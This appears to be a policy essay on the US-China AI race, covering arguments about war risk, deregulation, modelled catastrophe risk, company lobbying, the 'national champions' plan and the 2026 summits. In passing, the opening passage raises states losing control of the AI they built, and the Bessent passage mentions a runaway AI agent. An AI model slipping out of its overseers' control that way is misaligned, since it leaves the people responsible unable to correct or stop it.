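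In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are particularly concerned that a race could lead to war. AI capability is harder for governments to measure than the number of missiles or planes a rival has. Two states could each believe they would win, or one could attack because it thought it was about to fall behind. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI race might end with neither state in control of the AI it had built.

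Opposition to racing is hardest to defend when a rival will race whatever anyone else does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, but they consider such certainty about a rival unrealistic and argue that restraint makes a rival less likely to race. In 2025 they also thought no race to AGI had begun, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems. That view is harder to maintain since the Pentagon requested $46 billion for AI infrastructure, although Congress has resisted funding it.

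Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) for states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, first covertly and, as a last resort, with missiles. This might buy time for safety research. But better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers work without the huge data centres that are easiest to attack. If a project became too secure to sabotage covertly, missiles would be the only option left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether deterrence is wise and put more hope in agreements that each side can verify.

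### When each state fears its own rules

A country's safety rules bind only developers at home. At the launch of the Trump administration's AI plan in July 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against "regulating ourselves to death" while China caught up, according to The Japan News' *Trump Administration to Supercharge AI Sales to Allies, Loosen Environmental Rules* (2025). If that happened, he said, Americans should blame their own leaders. That May, the House of Representatives had voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was necessary to beat China, but the ban did not become law.

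Developers can use the same fear of falling behind to pressure a government that isn't trying to win the race. In 2023 Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. OpenAI stayed, but a government with that fear has to take such a threat seriously.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it rests on false promises of a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater national security. The gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so he sees little sense in giving up lasting protection for a lead that will soon disappear. His evidence on the lead is useful, but it can also support the other side, because people who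 believe that a short lead could be decisive would see a shrinking gap as a reason to hurry.

His second argument is that good rules slow companies down only a little and can even help them. He writes that companies say clear internal rules streamline their work, and that uncertainty about liability can paralyse them. He credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns the environment. One review he cites, by Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), concludes that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness.

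That research doesn't settle the question for AI. A carmaker that spends money on a cleaner engine gets a product some customers want, and it can catch up if it launches a year late. But an AI developer that spends a month testing for dangers to outsiders may get nothing back from its customers. Rules that cost little on average could also still delay a developer when a delay matters most. And when companies praise well-designed rules, they may mean rules they wrote themselves.

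A rough calculation suggests that a single safety measure would nevertheless set a country back only slightly. Suppose a rule added 20 percent to the computing cost of all AI research in one country, as much as OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds for the models it covers. By Gan's formula for arrival times, development that would have taken 18 months would take 19. With Gan's contest sensitivity, the country's chance of beating an equal rival would fall from 50 to 48 percent. Delays totaling ten months would lower it to 32 percent. Gan chose that sensitivity for companies competing over customers, so it may be wrong for states, but the difference between one month and ten shows why both sides of this argument can find examples. A government can adopt the rules that prevent the most harm per month of delay, but has to be more selective about the rest.

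Abiri's third argument, about security, is the strongest because it holds even if rules slow developers down. Weaker safeguards can let terrorists or a foreign intelligence service get the same dangerous tools. A rule that makes a model harder to steal may slow its developer by a few weeks but slow the rival by much more.

### How companies use the race

AI Now argues that companies talk about China to win public money and avoid rules, and their submissions to the US government contain plenty of supporting examples. In 2025 OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy would decide the outcome of a global competition, as Abiri documents. OpenAI also used the race to argue against limits on training models with copyrighted work, though it is hard to see why China's progress should determine what American companies owe authors.

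The government's 2025 plan offered companies much of what they wanted, including lighter environmental rules for data centres and the use of federal land. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, praised the plan because "we have to run fast", according to Mint's *Nvidia, AMD CEOs rally behind President Trump’s AI ‘action plan’*. Chen (2026) points out in *The Big AI State* that, besides removing rules, the administration is reducing the financial risk of building data centres, finding foreign customers for American AI and buying shares in important suppliers.

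Companies answer that the danger is real. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. They may well believe this, though the argument also helps their companies. OpenAI can also point out that it has proposed a national law on frontier AI, so it does not use the race as an argument against every rule.

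One way to test a company's sincerity is to see whether it supports measures that would slow China and also cost the company money. Nvidia does badly on this test. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump to lift restrictions on selling the company's H20 chip to China, and Mint reports that the administration reversed course after the two met. Huang has argued that Chinese developers would otherwise turn to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, and that America would lose its influence over them. He may be right, but Nvidia can then cite competition with China as a reason both to build more chips for Americans and to sell chips to the Chinese.

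### Two dozen national champions

The Wall Street Journal reported on 15 November 2026 that the Trump administration planned to name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Journal cited people familiar with the plans, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*.

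The plan grew out of an export programme that Trump ordered in July 2025. Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025) describes groups of companies offering packages of chips, models and other tools for the government to designate as priorities. Chosen companies could get federal financing, faster export licences and help with their foreign operations, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*. The aim is to persuade foreign governments and businesses to buy American AI instead of Chinese AI.

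The list of "national champions", a term that usually suggests one favoured company, includes more than two dozen, so the main American developers still compete with one another. If the programme brings them all about the same amount of foreign business, each has more to lose in a catastrophe and slightly less reason to rush, as with a contract shared equally. But if a foreign government chooses one model and keeps it for a decade, the programme could make arriving early more valuable.

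The programme would also give the Commerce Department, which recalled Fable 5 in June, more benefits to offer developers that cooperate and withhold from those that don't. Oddly, Anthropic is on the list even though the Pentagon has excluded it as a supply chain risk, so the government apparently regards the company as both a threat to its military and an asset to its exports.

Trump himself may undermine the plan to sell American AI to the world. Five days after the report, he said he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, though he admitted he hadn't yet discussed this with his advisers. He also suggested that exporting advanced chips had been "destructive", according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*.

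### One national project

A government could instead merge its developers. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission wanted the United States to win a race, but a merger could also appeal to people who want to end one, because developers in a single project have no reason to cut back on safety to beat each other.

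In Gan's model, going from three developers to two lengthens the race from 18 months to 27.7 and lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 53 percent. A single developer without rivals would move at the pace a common rule would set, with a risk of 6 percent. But Gan leaves out foreign rivals. If China had one developer as strong as each of three American ones, four developers would be racing, with a risk of 81 percent. Merging the three American developers into one would lower the risk to 53 percent, still far above the 6 percent for a single developer without rivals.

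Even this comparison probably makes a national project look safer than it would be. Gan assumes that each developer has the same computing power however many there are, but a real merger would combine their chips, and a government that created the project to win would be tempted to use them all. By Gan's formula, a project with the computing power of three developers, half of it used for research, would finish in about 12.5 months. Gan gives no risk figure for a period that short, but the risk is already 81 percent at 14.6 months.

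A national project would also have fewer people to restrain it. At present, an official can delay a model that a company built. In a national project, the same government would pay for the model, use it and decide whether it was safe, so a delay would look like the government's own failure. The commission's project would be easier to guard because it would have one site instead of several, but that would also give a frightened rival a single target.

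Rendall and colleagues want the United States to avoid provoking a race, and Beijing would struggle to see an openly declared project of this kind as anything but a provocation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would expect rivals to sabotage it. The White House has shown little public interest in favouring one developer. Its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote in May 2026 that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race*, 2026). She was not discussing a merger, and a government that believed it was losing might change its mind.

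### What Beijing wants from its developers

China's government buys AI for its police and armed forces, and facial-recognition companies have used police data to build commercial products. The government also invests directly, including through a state-backed AI industry fund set up in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). That is a lot for start-ups, but less than a fifth of what the Pentagon requested for AI infrastructure in a single year. Both governments also spend money on AI that these figures don't include.

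In some respects, China regulates its AI developers more tightly than the United States does. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The service must also uphold "core socialist values". But the rules do not apply to research that a company does not release to the public, so they can delay the release of a chatbot without slowing the development of a more capable model.

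Regulation can also steer companies towards work the state wants. The legal scholar Angela Zhang, whom Abiri cites, argues that Beijing used its crackdown on internet platforms to push large technology companies towards AI and driverless cars. An American developer may obey an official to keep a contract or a licence, but Beijing could probably redirect Chinese developers faster because they have seen what happened to companies that fell out of favour.

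Beijing's aims are less clear. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mainly aims to spread AI through the economy, with a target of more than 70 percent use of AI devices and agents by 2027. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025, cited in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) found no sign of a race to AGI in China's public statements or in the available evidence on its investment. Rendall and colleagues still thought in October 2026 that China did not appear "bent on racing to superintelligence".

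This evidence is limited, because a government secretly trying to win the race would not announce it, and low spending on giant models may partly reflect American restrictions on chips. A Chinese company could also pursue AGI while its government mainly wanted better factories. But an American official who treats every Chinese advance as a step towards world domination is assuming something the public record does not show.

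The two countries do compete for customers. Huawei and other Chinese companies have expanded in Europe and Latin America, and the national champions programme is meant to counter this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not call this competition a race to AGI, because it has no end point. A country that loses a sale this year can win one next year, so competition for markets gives a government much less reason to accept a catastrophic risk than a contest for permanent dominance would.

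### Talks in Washington and Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials discussed AI before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

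In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the governments were setting up the channel so that each could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A warning could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate cyberattack. But a government may put off giving one until it has no choice, because it would have to admit an embarrassing accident to its main rival.

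Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi wanted the countries to keep AI under human control.

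The military promise resembles the limit on autonomous weapons that Anthropic had refused to drop from its Pentagon contract. It could make accidental war less likely, but it covers how armies use AI, so developers can still build more capable models as fast as before. Trump also opposed global rules that might constrain AI at the Shenzhen meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

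The reported terms include no limit on speed and no inspections. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, rivals can restrain themselves only if each can see fairly quickly what the other is doing. Exchanging test methods would be useful because each government would learn how the other looks for danger, but neither would learn whether the other has stopped when it finds some. Large data centres are visible enough to make some inspection possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest economic sanctions for a state that breaks an agreement.

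Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. If the controls work, they may lengthen the American lead and give developers more time to work on safety. But they also look to Beijing like a move in the race, because slowing a rival is part of racing. In the game above, that could persuade China to race even if it would rather hold back. Trump told Fox News that he might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
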